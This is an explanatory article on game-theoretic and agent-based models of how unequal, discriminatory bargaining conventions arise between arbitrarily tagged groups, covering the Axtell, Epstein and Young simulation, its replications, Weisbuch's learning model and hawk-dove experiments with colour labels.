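# How unequal and discriminatory conventions emerge between social categories

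## Bargaining, conventions and visible categories

In many societies, people in one social category regularly get a better share than people in another when they divide things such as pay, housework or inherited land. Economists and philosophers use game theory to study how such rules arise. In their models, the rules can arise even when the categories don't differ in ability, wealth or preferences, as long as people can see who belongs to which category and learn from experience. Most of this work builds on one small bargaining problem.

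### Dividing a pie

Suppose Ana and Ben jointly own a holiday cottage and have to split the year's rent. Neither has a better claim than the other. Each writes down the share they want without seeing the other's note. If the two shares add up to 100 percent or less, both get what they wrote. If they add up to more, in the simplest version, both get nothing. Game theorists call this the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash, who published on the bargaining problem in 1950.

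In the full game a player can name any share, which makes the analysis of whole populations hard, so later models usually allow only a few demands. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, let players ask for 30, 50 or 70 percent. The payoffs are then as follows, with Ana's first:

| | Ben asks for 30 | Ben asks for 50 | Ben asks for 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
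| **Ana asks for 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | **30, 70** |
| **Ana asks for 50** | 50, 30 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **Ana asks for 70** | **70, 30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the three bold cells, neither owner can gain by changing their own demand alone. Such a pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, called "pure" if nobody picks at random. In the cell where Ana asks for 70 and Ben for 30, Ben would get nothing if he raised his demand to 50, because the total would be 120. If Ana lowered hers to 50, she would lose 20 and Ben would gain nothing. In every unbolded cell, at least one owner could gain by changing their demand. Where both ask for 30, for example, 40 percent of the rent is unclaimed, and either owner could have it by asking for 70. The equilibria therefore all divide the whole rent, but the payoffs don't determine who gets the larger share.

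Ana's best reply is the demand with the highest expected payoff, given what she expects Ben to do. If she is sure he will ask for 70, her best reply is 30. Usually she is not sure, and has to judge from experience. Suppose she has dealt with ten people before, of whom five asked for 70, three for 50 and two for 30, and she expects Ben to behave like a random one of them. Asking for 30 always succeeds, so its expected payoff is 30. Asking for 50 succeeds half the time, so its expected payoff is 25. Asking for 70 succeeds only against the two who asked for 30, so its expected payoff is 14. Her best reply is therefore 30. If three of the ten had asked for 70, five for 50 and two for 30, asking for 50 would have an expected payoff of 35 and would be her best reply.

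The zeros in the table are what each player gets if they fail to agree, called the outside option or disagreement point. It need not be zero. If Ana has a standing offer worth 40 to fall back on, she will never settle for 30, and the equilibrium in which Ben gets 70 disappears. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor 2022) keeps both players' outside options below the low demand, so all three equilibria survive.

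### Conventions

Conventions exist in populations that repeatedly face the same problem. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The usual example is driving on the right. Each driver has reason to do it as long as the others do, and driving on the left would have worked just as well.

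Lewis's full definition is stricter, because it also requires that people have roughly the same preferences over all the possible outcomes and that the whole arrangement is common knowledge among them. This fits traffic but not the rent, where Ana and Ben would each like 70. The bargaining literature therefore uses a looser sense, in which a convention is a pattern of behavior that each person does best to follow as long as the others do, although another pattern would also have worked. LaCroix and O'Connor use the word in about this way. They avoid "norm" because they think models this simple probably miss much of what makes human behavior normative. Axtell and colleagues do say "norm", but they also mean a self-perpetuating pattern. Neither usage implies that people approve of the convention, since someone who would love to see it gone may still do best by following it.

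### Two ways to learn

In these models, conventions emerge from many separate encounters, without anyone designing or voting on them. Modelers mostly use one of two learning rules to represent how this happens.

One rule is to make the best reply to remembered encounters. In the version by Axtell and colleagues, each person remembers the demands of their last *m* opponents, uses the frequencies of those demands as a forecast and makes the best reply, as Ana did with her ten. With a small probability ε, the person makes a random demand instead. People with different histories hold different beliefs, some of them wrong. But if everyone remembers only demands of 50, everyone asks for 50, which adds another 50 to their opponents' memories, so people keep asking for 50.

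The other rule is the replicator dynamics, a set of equations from evolutionary biology. Write $x_i$ for the share of a group that makes demand $i$, and $a_{ij}$ for the payoff of demand $i$ against demand $j$. Within one group that plays against itself,

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}), \qquad \pi_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j, \qquad \bar{\pi} = \sum_i x_i\pi_i .$$

Here $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which the share changes, $\pi_i$ the average payoff of demand $i$ and $\bar{\pi}$ the average payoff in the group. A demand that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less dies out. For two groups A and B that play against each other, *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016) gives the corresponding pair:

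$$\dot{x}^A_i = x^A_i(\pi^A_i - \bar{\pi}^A), \quad \pi^A_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x^B_j; \qquad \dot{x}^B_i = x^B_i(\pi^B_i - \bar{\pi}^B), \quad \pi^B_i = \sum_j b_{ij}x^A_j .$$

The $b_{ij}$ are group B's payoffs. Success is relative to one's own group, while the payoffs depend on what the other group does.

The economist H. Peyton Young, who co-developed the 30-50-70 model, has objected to applying the replicator dynamics to people, because the equation was made for animals that inherit their behavior, while people act on beliefs and desires. The usual reply is that people imitate each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a rule that yields the replicator dynamics, in which each person looks at someone picked at random and, if that person earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. But pure imitators can never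 adopt a demand that nobody around them makes. Best-reply learners treat other people's habits as fixed when those people are learning too, and they never give up a payoff today to change how others behave later. Neither rule describes human psychology accurately, so a result that appears under both, as unequal conventions between groups do, deserves more trust than one that depends on either rule alone.

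Under any such rule, where a population ends up can depend on where it starts. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms estimated the basin for equal division of a cake of ten slices, using a single population under the replicator dynamics. About 62 percent of random starting points led to everyone asking for five slices. Most work on the evolution of fairness starts from results like this one, which are fairly encouraging. Equal division becomes almost certain if people are somewhat more likely to meet partners who make the same demand.

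### What a tag changes

The people in Skyrms's model all look alike, so a rule that everyone follows has to give everyone the same instruction. If everyone asks for 70% of the pie, every bargain fails. If everyone asks for 30%, much of the pie goes to waste. The two demands add up to the whole pie only when everyone asks for 50%. A 70/30 split cannot be the rule, because nothing distinguishes the person who should get more.

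Without a shared rule, a population can remain in a fractious state where some people demand much, others demand little, and many divisions fail. In the 30-50-70 game under the replicator dynamics, four-sevenths of the population in this state ask for 70 and three-sevenths ask for 30. The high demanders succeed three times in seven, so they average 30, which is what the low demanders always get. Nobody gains by switching, and a newcomer who asked for 50 would average only about 21. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, describes the low demanders as the majority in this state. That is true of milder splits, such as 40 and 60, where two-thirds ask for 40, but with 30 and 70 the high demanders are the majority.

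Suppose each person now has a tag, a visible mark such as green or yellow that has no link to ability or preference. Each person can then follow a two-part rule, such as "ask greens for 50 and yellows for 30". Within each color, the options are still equal sharing or a fractious state. Between the colors, O'Connor lists three stable outcomes: both sides ask for 50, greens ask for 70 and yellows for 30, or the reverse. Everyone can follow the rule "greens get 70, yellows get 30" because it assigns a different demand to each color. Other differences could also determine who gets more. Under the rule "whoever already holds the thing keeps it", for example, the loser changes from one meeting to the next. A tag stays with the person, so the same people lose every time.

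The fractious mix is no longer stable between the groups. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) describes a general pattern in which the one-population replicator dynamics typically settle on mixtures, while the two-population version settles only on strict equilibria, where anyone who deviates alone does worse. If both groups start at the four-sevenths mix and a few extra greens happen to ask yellows for 70, yellows now do better by asking for 30, so fewer of them ask for 70. That makes 70 a safer demand for greens, so more of them adopt it, which gives yellows still more reason to ask for 30. The process ends with every green asking for 70 and every yellow for 30.

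Equal sharing is also within reach, and a stripped-down case shows where the line runs. Let greens choose only between 50 and 70, and yellows only between 30 and 50. Write $g$ for the share of greens who ask for 70 and $y$ for the share of yellows who ask for 30. The two-group equations become

$$\dot{g} = g(1-g)(70y - 50), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(50g - 20).$$

Greens increasingly ask for 70 when more than five-sevenths of yellows (about 71 percent) ask for 30. Yellows increasingly ask for 30 when more than 40 percent of greens ask for 70. A population that starts with $g$ at 50 percent and $y$ at 80 percent therefore ends in the unequal convention, while one that starts at 30 and 60 percent ends in an equal split. If only one of $g$ and $y$ starts above its threshold, the result depends on how fast each group changes its demands.

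Once the unequal convention is in place, a yellow who asks for 50 gets nothing, and a green who asks for 50 out of decency gives up 20 that nobody receives. The convention is also perfectly efficient, since greens and yellows together average 50 per person, just as they would under the equity norm, where both sides demand half. Compared with the fractious state, where everybody averaged 30, the yellows have gained nothing and the greens have taken the entire improvement. The argument that groups tend to find equal sharing because it wastes the least is therefore a good one for a population without tags, but not between groups, where the unequal convention wastes no more than the equal one.

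Mistakes can still upset any of these states. A state is stochastically stable if the population spends nearly all its time there in the very long run when mistakes are rare. When people remember ten encounters, equal sharing is harder to upset than the unequal convention. Under equal sharing, five partners must mistakenly ask for 70 before a person does better by asking for 30. Under the unequal convention, a green does better by asking for 50 after only three yellows mistakenly ask for 50, because asking for 70 would then succeed seven times in ten and earn 49 on average. Axtell and colleagues report that equal sharing within and between groups is the only stochastically stable state when memories are long and the population is large relative to them, though unequal conventions can still last beyond any realistic time horizon.

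This explanation assumes that greens and yellows both sort their experiences by color, rather than by height or accent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden has argued that learning models generally take such agreement for granted, since people can coordinate on past patterns only if they already share a sense of which patterns to carry forward. LaCroix and O'Connor respond with sociological evidence that people do generalize from individuals to whole categories, above all to gender, race and age. This evidence is decent support for using tags to represent those categories, but it does not explain how a trivial mark comes to matter in the first place.

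### Conventions, tastes and averages

Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination broadly, as different treatment of ostensibly equal people based solely on their observable identities. Such treatment can arise from a discriminatory convention, under which members of one category regularly get a larger share than members of another when the two meet. Economists have traditionally explained discrimination in two other ways.

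Taste-based discrimination comes from a preference against a group. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, employers dislike hiring Black workers even though they are just as productive as white workers, and this dislike acts like an extra cost of hiring them. In the cottage example, Ana, who is green, would be treating Ben worse because she minds dealing with yellows. If she stopped minding, she would no longer have that reason to treat him worse.

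Statistical discrimination occurs, even without dislike, when a decision-maker who cares only about something like productivity cannot observe it exactly and uses group membership as a clue. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, an employer sees a noisy test score and estimates a worker's productivity as a weighted average of that score and the mean of the worker's group. The noisier the test, the more weight the group mean gets. If the weights are equal and the group means are 100 and 90, two workers who both score 110 get estimates of 105 and 100. With a perfect test, both estimates would be 110.

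Ana may follow a discriminatory convention even if she likes yellows and knows that Ben is her equal in every respect. She asks for 70 because she expects him to ask for 30, and he asks for 30 because he expects her to ask for 70. These best replies would change only if their expectations about each other's demands changed, not if Ana felt differently about yellows or had a better test of Ben's abilities.

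The convention differs from statistical discrimination, although Ana does draw a conclusion about Ben from his group. She predicts what he will demand, and yellows demand little only because the convention exists. The most similar theory is one Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1973, in which employers' beliefs are self-fulfilling. If employers expect few members of a group to acquire skills, skills pay less for that group, and fewer of its members acquire them. As Onuchic points out, the groups' interests do not conflict in the best-known formal version, by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, because the disadvantaged group could move to the better equilibrium without anyone in the other group losing. The bargaining convention differs in a way that matters in practice, since a move to equal shares would make every green lose 20 at each meeting with a yellow.

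## Classes from meaningless tags: the Axtell, Epstein and Young model

The 30-50-70 game comes from a computer model that Axtell and colleagues published as a working paper in 2000 and as a book chapter in 2001. They asked whether a society could split into an upper and a lower class if its members started equal and differed only in a visible mark. They adapted a bargaining model that Young had published in 1993, gave half of a simulated population a dark tag and the other half a light one, and let everyone learn from experience.

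### The rules of the simulation

In each period, the program draws N/2 random pairs from a population of N agents. An agent therefore bargains once per period on average, though it may bargain twice in one period and not at all in the next. When two agents meet, each sees the other's tag. With probability ε, an agent makes a random demand. Otherwise, it makes the best reply to the demands it remembers from up to *m* past opponents with that tag, choosing at random if several demands tie for best. It then stores the opponent's demand in place of the oldest one in memory.

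A random pick matches the best reply one time in three, so with ε at 0.2, an agent does not play its best reply in about 13 percent of its bargains.

Because agents keep separate records for each tag, the population in effect plays three games at once: darks with darks, lights with lights, and darks with lights. A dark agent's experience with lights doesn't affect how it treats other darks. The tag has no other effect, since all agents have the same memory length, rule and payoffs. Axtell and colleagues don't say whether an agent remembers *m* opponents altogether or *m* of each color. Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011) assume *m* of each in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, and the counts below use the same assumption.

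An agent finds its best reply in the same way as Ana did. Write $p_{30}$, $p_{50}$ and $p_{70}$ for the shares of each demand in the relevant memory. The expected payoffs are then

$$U(30) = 30, \qquad U(50) = 50\,(p_{30} + p_{50}), \qquad U(70) = 70\,p_{30}.$$

Asking for 50 yields more on average than asking for 30 if fewer than two-fifths of remembered opponents asked for 70. Asking for 70 yields more than asking for 30 if more than three-sevenths asked for 30. All three demands yield the same average when about 43 percent of remembered opponents asked for 30, 17 percent for 50 and 40 percent for 70. This point of indifference matters for the replications.

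### What the simulated societies did

Axtell and colleagues first ran the model without tags, with 100 agents, a memory of 10 and ε at 0.2. One population had reached the equity norm after 80 periods. Another, which started from different memories, was in a fractious state after 150 periods and stayed there for more than a billion. Its members got about a quarter of the pie per bargain, half what equal sharing yields. The same agent would ask for 70 at one time and 30 at another, so no classes formed.

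They also could not learn their way out. Someone who remembers only 30s and 70s never does best by asking for 50, because asking for 70 succeeds against the same opponents and brings more. People can start to remember 50s only after someone asks for 50 by mistake.

For the tagged runs, they used 50 dark and 50 light agents, a memory of 20 and ε at 0.2. They varied only the random starting memories, and illustrated four outcomes:

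| Periods elapsed | Dark with dark | Light with light | Dark with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | equal shares | equal shares | equal shares |
| 150 | equal shares | fractious | equal shares |
| 225 | equal shares | equal shares | darks get 70, lights 30 |
| 260 | equal shares | fractious | darks get 70, lights 30 |

In the run with 225 periods, agents follow a discriminatory convention whenever they bargain with the other color and share equally with their own. About half of an agent's bargains are with its own color, so, ignoring mistakes, darks average 60 per bargain and lights 40.

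Axtell and colleagues found the last outcome, a united elite above a divided lower class, the most interesting and also disturbing. If the lights do as badly among themselves as the untagged fractious population did, they average about 28 per bargain. They could raise this to 40 by sharing equally with each other, without reducing what the darks get. But each light agent is already making its best reply to what it remembers, so none has a reason to switch.

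These four runs show that such outcomes are possible, but Axtell and colleagues do not report how often each occurs. Later attempts to repeat the runs suggest that this omission was important.

### Counting the mistakes

The payoff formulas also show why, as Axtell and colleagues proved, only equal sharing is stochastically stable. Suppose that everyone has been following a convention for so long that their memories contain nothing else. An agent will abandon it once mistakes by its opponents fill enough of its memory to change its best reply. There are six ways for this to happen if all the mistakes are of one kind:

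| Convention in place | Whose memory | Mistaken demand | New best reply | Share needed | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity norm | anyone's | 70 | 30 | more than 2/5 | **9** |
| Equity norm | anyone's | 30 | 70 | more than 5/7 | 15 |
| Discriminatory | upper group's | 50 | 50 | more than 2/7 | **6** |
| Discriminatory | upper group's | 70 | 30 | more than 4/7 | 12 |
| Discriminatory | lower group's | 30 | 70 | more than 3/7 | 9 |
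| Discriminatory | lower group's | 50 | 50 | more than 3/5 | 13 |

In the discriminatory convention, dark agents ask lights for 70. The way out that requires the fewest mistakes begins when some lights mistakenly ask a dark agent for 50. If these 50s make up a share $q$ of the dark agent's memory, its usual demand yields $70(1-q)$ on average, while a demand for 50 always succeeds and yields 50. The second is larger when $q$ exceeds 2/7, so six 50s in a memory of 20 are enough to make the agent switch to 50.

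Fewer mistaken demands are needed to disrupt the equity norm if they are for 70 rather than 30. If 70s make up a share $q$ of an agent's memory, demanding 50 yields an expected $50(1-q)$, which falls below the guaranteed 30 from demanding 30 when $q$ exceeds 2/5. In a memory of 20 demands, eight 70s produce a tie, and nine make the agent switch to demanding 30.

A difference of three mistakes is large when mistakes are rare. With ε at 0.1, any particular wrong demand has a probability of one in 30. The chance of six such mistakes in a row is about one in 730 million, and the chance of nine in a row is about one in 20 trillion, or 27,000 times smaller. This ratio grows as ε falls, which gives the equity norm its advantage in the long run.

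Six mistakes convert only one dark agent, though. The change can then spread without further mistakes, because asking lights for 50 is now the convert's best reply. A light agent that meets this demand in 13 of its last 20 bargains with darks starts asking for 50 as well, and other darks that bargain with it remember that demand. In a group of fifty, one convert's demands will usually be too few to change what lights ask for, and the convert will forget the mistakes as new encounters replace them. The whole society switches only if many agents convert at about the same time or a very lucky series of pairings occurs, and both become less likely as the population grows.

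### Why the long run may never arrive

In simulations, Axtell and colleagues started ten untagged agents in the fractious state and measured how many periods they took to reach the equity norm. With ε at 0.1, the average was over 100,000 periods for a memory of 13 and on the order of a million for a memory of 18. The wait grew exponentially with both the length of memory and the number of agents.

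They described this situation with a term from physics, "broken ergodicity". A process like this one is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and the share of time it spends in each state in the long run does not depend on where it began. The model is ergodic because mistakes are always possible. Its ergodicity is "broken" in the sense that the population stays in some regions for longer than any period of interest, so in practice the starting point and early accidents decide what an observer will see.

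Axtell and colleagues make this precise with a rate of escape $R$, the inverse of the average waiting time. If a society lasts $T$ periods and $T$ is much shorter than $1/R$, the chance that it changes regime is roughly $T \times R$. They count ergodicity as effectively broken when this chance is below some small level, such as 0.001. With a memory of 18, $R$ is about one in a million, so the chance is below 0.001 for any society that lasts less than 1,000 periods. Weisbuch (2018), in *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, notes that a person who bargained once a day for 80 years would play 29,200 games. Over that many periods, the ten agents would have about a 3 percent chance of escaping. For a population of realistic size, the chance would be far smaller.

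All these figures are for the fractious state without tags. Axtell and colleagues did not estimate how long the discriminatory class regimes last, although the introduction to their working paper announces an estimate and Onuchic credits the simulations with one. They report that exits from these regimes were too rare to study, even with ten agents of each tag, a memory of 10 and ε at 0.1, and they leave the expected duration as an open problem. Those settings should have made escape easy, and earlier escapes from the fractious state had taken only some thousands of periods on average.

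The best-reply rule makes it plausible that class regimes are more durable than fractious ones. In a fractious population with a memory of 20, four remembered 50s can be enough to make 50 the best reply, if the other memories have the right balance of 30s and 70s. Under the discriminatory convention, six are needed. An exact calculation was not feasible because, even if one ignores the order of memories, which doesn't affect the best reply, ten untagged agents with a memory of 10 can be in more than 10<sup>18</sup> states.

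How far this undermines the long-run result depends on features that the model simplifies. Axtell and colleagues point out that waits can be much shorter where people bargain mainly with neighbors, since a small neighborhood can switch on its own. The model also treats mistakes as independent, whereas people who want to end a convention can coordinate their departures from it. With random pairing and independent mistakes, however, the proven eventual shift to equal sharing would probably come too late to help people living under another convention.

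### Attempts to repeat the result

Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the simulation and confirmed the results without tags, including the growth of waiting times with memory and population. In the runs with tags, discrimination never emerged at the published settings of 100 agents and a memory of 20, although they had contacted Axtell to make sure they were using the same decision rule. It emerged only after they reduced the society to ten agents of each tag, with a memory of five and ε at 0.05. In a related paper, *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares also found no discrimination under the original rule. Both papers describe their results as agreeing with the original, and they do agree on which regimes are possible, but classes arose less easily in the new simulations.

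The starting memories may explain some of the discrepancy. In both replications, agents begin with random memories. An agent that remembers equal numbers of 30s, 50s and 70s expects 33.3 from asking for 50, 30 from asking for 30 and 23.3 from asking for 70, so this balance favors equal sharing from the start. Few agents with long memories are likely to begin far from it, but agents with a memory of five are much more likely to. Axtell and colleagues started at least some of their untagged runs near the point of indifference, where only 17 percent of memories are 50s. If they did the same in the tagged runs, their starting memories favored equal sharing less. They say only that the starting states were random and differed between runs.

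The 2011 replication also tested agents that begin with an empty memory and fill it one encounter at a time. After its first bargain, an agent remembers only one demand. It next demands 70 if that demand was 30, 30 if it was 70, and 50 if it was 50, so two of the three possible first experiences lead away from equal sharing. Untagged populations that started this way drifted toward the fractious state at first and took longer to reach the equity norm, but most reached it when noise was low enough for a norm to form.

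A change in the decision rule had a larger effect. Poza and colleagues let agents reply only to the most common demand in their memory. Suppose that an agent remembers eight 30s, seven 50s and five 70s. Under the original rule it asks for 50, because the expected payoff is 37.5, compared with 28 for asking for 70. Under the simpler rule it expects a demand of 30, so it asks for 70. Discrimination between the tags emerged much more often with this rule, and all the published regimes appeared. Poza and colleagues used the same rule when they placed the agents on a grid, where they bargained only with neighbors.

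The simpler rule removes both advantages of equal sharing. An evenly mixed memory no longer favors 50. And because only the most common demand in memory affects behavior, it takes 11 identical mistakes out of 20 to displace the old best reply under either convention, compared with six or nine under the original rule. Poza and colleagues defend the simpler rule as closer to how people decide, arguing that people do not compute averages in their heads. If so, the original model understates how easily classes form. But neither replication tested the rule on people, and someone who has met seven 50s and five 70s may well remember that a demand for 70 is risky.

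In the same untagged setting, Poza and colleagues found that the size of the unequal shares also affected how long the fractious state lasted. They varied the low demand between 5 and 45 percent, with the high demand always making up the rest of the pie. Their 2011 paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. In the results section, they report that the fractious state lasts longer when the demands are far apart, but in the conclusions they report that it lasts longer when the low demand is higher, and therefore closer to the high demand. The payoff formulas don't support either version across the whole range, because the smallest share of 50s that can make 50 the best reply in a fractious population is greatest when the low demand is about 29 percent and shrinks on both sides of that.

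The same formulas apply to conventions between groups. If the unequal shares are 60 and 40 instead of 70 and 30, four mistakes out of 20 are enough to overturn the discriminatory convention and five to overturn the equity norm. Both are more fragile than before, and equal sharing has lost most of its advantage in resisting mistakes.

### Emergence or persistence?

The physicist Gérard Weisbuch went further and replaced the way the agents learn. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, kept the game and the tags, but his agents do not remember what their opponents demanded. They remember how well their own demands paid. For each demand $i$, an agent has a preference $J_i$, which it updates after every bargain, and it chooses its next demand with probability $P_i$:

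$$J_i \leftarrow (1-\gamma)J_i + \pi_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{\beta J_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta J_k}}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the payoff the agent has just received from demand $i$, and zero for the two demands it did not make. The parameter γ sets how fast old payoffs fade. With γ at 0.05, an agent that always gets half the pie ends up with a preference of 0.5/0.05 = 10 for that demand. The parameter β sets how strongly agents favor the demand with the highest preference. They choose almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always choose that demand when β is large. Economists call this a "logit" choice rule.

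Without tags and with γ at 0.05, agents remain undecided if β is below about 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.57, they all come to ask for 50. Above 0.57, the outcome depends on their initial preferences. Everyone may ask for 50, everyone may ask for 30, or some may always ask for 70 and others always for 30.

To study tags, Weisbuch set up two groups of 100 agents with β at 2. He gave the first group roughly equal preferences for the three demands and tried many combinations for the second. The discriminatory convention was stable, but it appeared only when the second group already leaned toward asking for 70, and never from unbiased random starts. Weisbuch concluded that learning can strengthen an existing bias and make it permanent, so the model better explains why discrimination persists than how it emerges. He suggested wars and invasions as historical sources of the initial bias.

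Two features of his set-up lead to this result. First, equal sharing starts with the same advantage as in the replications. When both groups make each demand equally often, asking for 70 earns the least on average, so agents in both groups choose it less over time unless one group begins with a strong preference for it. Second, his agents almost stop experimenting once they have settled. With β at 2 and γ at 0.1, Weisbuch puts the chance that an agent departs from its usual demand at roughly 8 in 10 million for an agent used to getting 70, 4 in 100,000 for one used to 50 and 2 in 1,000 for one used to 30. In the original model, agents make a random demand as often as once in ten bargains. These random demands can move agents from one regime to another long after the start, while Weisbuch's agents mostly stay in the regime that their initial preferences led to.

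Such rigidity is hard to defend as a model of how people behave. In the outcome where everyone asks for 30, 40 percent of every pie goes to waste, and any agent could more than double its income by asking for 70. The agents don't discover this because they learn only from the demands they make, and they have almost stopped asking for anything but 30. An agent in the original model would notice that its opponents kept asking for 30 and would raise its demand at once.

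Weisbuch also never observed a fractious state in which agents keep switching between high and low demands. He suspects that the constant rate of random demands produced it in the original model. This is unlikely, because in their appendix Axtell and colleagues identify a lasting mixture of 30s and 70s in the version without random demands. Agents in that version switch because their recent opponents happened to demand 30 more or less often, information that Weisbuch's agents do not use.

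Because Weisbuch changed the learning rule, his results are weak evidence about what the original rule would do. They carry more weight together with the failed replication, which kept the original rule and the published settings. Under either rule, unequal conventions between the groups seem to be rare when large populations with long memories start from neutral conditions. The claim that such conventions last once they exist still stands, and Weisbuch's version strengthens it, because its unequal outcome is a stable end state, while the original model's is very long-lasting but temporary.

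Whether a convention counts as emergent depends heavily on how large the initial bias has to be. Axtell and colleagues called anything that arises from the local interactions of agents "emergent", which includes a convention that grows out of a small accidental imbalance. Weisbuch tried only a few values for the initial preferences, each double the last, so his results don't show how small an imbalance would be enough. In the society of twenty agents with a memory of five, random starting memories and chance were enough to produce the convention without a conquest.

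## Hawk–dove contests and experiments with color labels

In the 30-50-70 game, groups can settle on either equal sharing or an unequal convention, and equal sharing usually prevailed when others rebuilt the model of Axtell and colleagues. The hawk–dove game, which biologists devised to study fights between animals, has no equal convention. If both sides hold back and share, each can gain by turning aggressive, so when two groups can tell each other apart, one tends to get more than the other. Economists have also run this game in the laboratory with people who differ only in the color of a card.

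### Settling a fight by a label

Suppose two animals meet over something worth $V$ to each of them. An animal that plays hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. One that plays dove only makes a display, and retreats if the other attacks. A hawk therefore takes the whole prize from a dove. Two doves are equally likely to end up with it, so each averages $V/2$. When two hawks fight, one wins $V$ and the other suffers an injury that costs $C$, so each averages $(V-C)/2$. With $V$ at 4 and $C$ at 6, an animal's payoffs are:

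| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays hawk** | −1 | 4 |
| **Plays dove** | 0 | 2 |

If the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize, a player's best reply is to play dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game, because each player does best by choosing differently from the other. In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, each does best by making the same choice as the other.

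If nothing distinguishes the players, the population settles at the mix where hawks and doves earn the same average payoff. If $p$ is the share of hawks, hawks average $-p + 4(1-p)$ and doves average $2(1-p)$. These are equal when $p$ is 2/3, or $V/C$ in general. Everyone then averages 2/3, compared with 2 if they all played dove, because four in nine meetings are fights.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, asked what changes when the two animals differ in some way that both can observe. One may fight better or have more to gain, but the paper's most surprising result is that a difference can settle contests even if it affects neither the prize nor the outcome of a fight. They doubted that any real difference is entirely without such effects.

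In some contests, one animal is the owner, who got there first, and the other is an intruder. If all animals follow the rule "play hawk if owner, dove if intruder", which later writers call the bourgeois strategy, nobody fights. An animal that is owner half the time averages a payoff of 2. A mutant that always plays hawk gets 4 as owner but −1 as intruder, for an average of 1.5, and one that always plays dove averages 1. Since no rare mutant does better, the rule is an evolutionarily stable strategy. The reverse rule, under which owners give way to intruders, is also stable, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on which role goes with which behavior.

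Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment on swallowtail butterflies, whose males occupy hilltops where females come to mate. A newcomer normally leaves when the resident challenges it. The experimenter let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so that each had reason to behave as its owner, and then released both on the same day. The two had a long and damaging fight. The reverse rule, in which the owner gives way to the intruder, is very rare in nature. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2021), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, cite a survey that found it in only one species, compared with 84 in which owners win. Ownership is therefore probably less arbitrary than the simplest model assumes, perhaps because owners value what they hold more than intruders do.

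### Rotating roles and permanent ones

Owners and intruders can trade places, while a social category usually stays with a person for life, and this changes who benefits from the rule. In the example, the average payoffs per meeting are:

| | Favored side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Roles that rotate | 2 | 2 |
| Permanent label, meetings across labels | 4 | 0 |
| Permanent label, half of all meetings across labels | 2 1/3 | 1/3 |

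The last row assumes that meetings within each label remain at the mix of two-thirds hawks. Rotation triples everyone's payoff. A permanent label prevents just as much fighting between the groups, but the favored side gains more than the total benefit, leaving the dove side worse off than with no rule. The discriminatory convention in the 30-50-70 game was less harsh, because it left the lower group no worse off than the fractious state. Here, a dove earns something only when it meets another dove, and under the rule the favored side never plays dove against the other side. Still, a member of the losing side who plays hawk alone does worse, getting −1 instead of 0.

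Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that individuals occupy both roles at different times. They remarked that animals might also settle contests by a fixed physical mark, such as skin color, but that natural selection would then favor the winning mark. Over generations, more animals would carry it. The learning models in this field lack this correction because people in them change their demands but not their tags.

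In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, the biologist Alan Grafen (1987) raised a different objection to permanent roles. He pointed out that $V$ and $C$ depend on the rule the population follows. The cost of losing a fight is the future the loser gives up by fighting instead of retreating. An animal that can breed only on a territory, in a population where owners always win and vacant territories are rare, has almost no future to give up. If its cost of losing falls from 6 to 3, attacking a hawk has an average payoff of 0.5 and retreating has a payoff of 0, so it attacks. Grafen called this the "desperado effect", and called a difference "divisive" if respecting it creates individuals who will always lose from some point in their lives onward. Adult body size is divisive, but age is not if the old win, since the young can expect to grow old.

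A permanent social label is divisive by this definition, though Grafen wrote about animals. The argument applies only where the contests decide most of what matters to the losers, so it doesn't rule out discriminatory conventions. A rule about who gives way on the pavement can last indefinitely, but people have much less reason to comply with a rule that shuts their group out of land, work and marriage. Laboratory experiments can't test this because the experimenter fixes the payoffs in advance, and they stay the same however badly one side does.

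### Red and blue cards in Sydney

*Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) reports the largest experiment on arbitrary labels in this game. It involved 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, in 32 sessions of 16 to 26 people each. In 24 of the sessions, an instructor shuffled a pack of half red and half blue cards in front of everyone, and each person drew one. Everyone could see that the colors were random, and neither color outnumbered the other.

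The participants then played hawk–dove 32 times against changing, anonymous opponents of both colors. Two hawks lost 2 Australian dollars each, and two doves got 1 dollar each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 2 dollars and the dove got nothing. The screen referred to the choices only by number. Before choosing, each player saw the opponent's color and predicted what the opponent would do. After each round, players saw how often reds and blues had chosen each option and how much each color had earned on average.

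This game came first in 16 of the color sessions. In 15 of them, one color gained a stable advantage, on average by about round 16. Blue gained it nine times and red six times, about what one would expect if chance events in the early rounds determined which color did.

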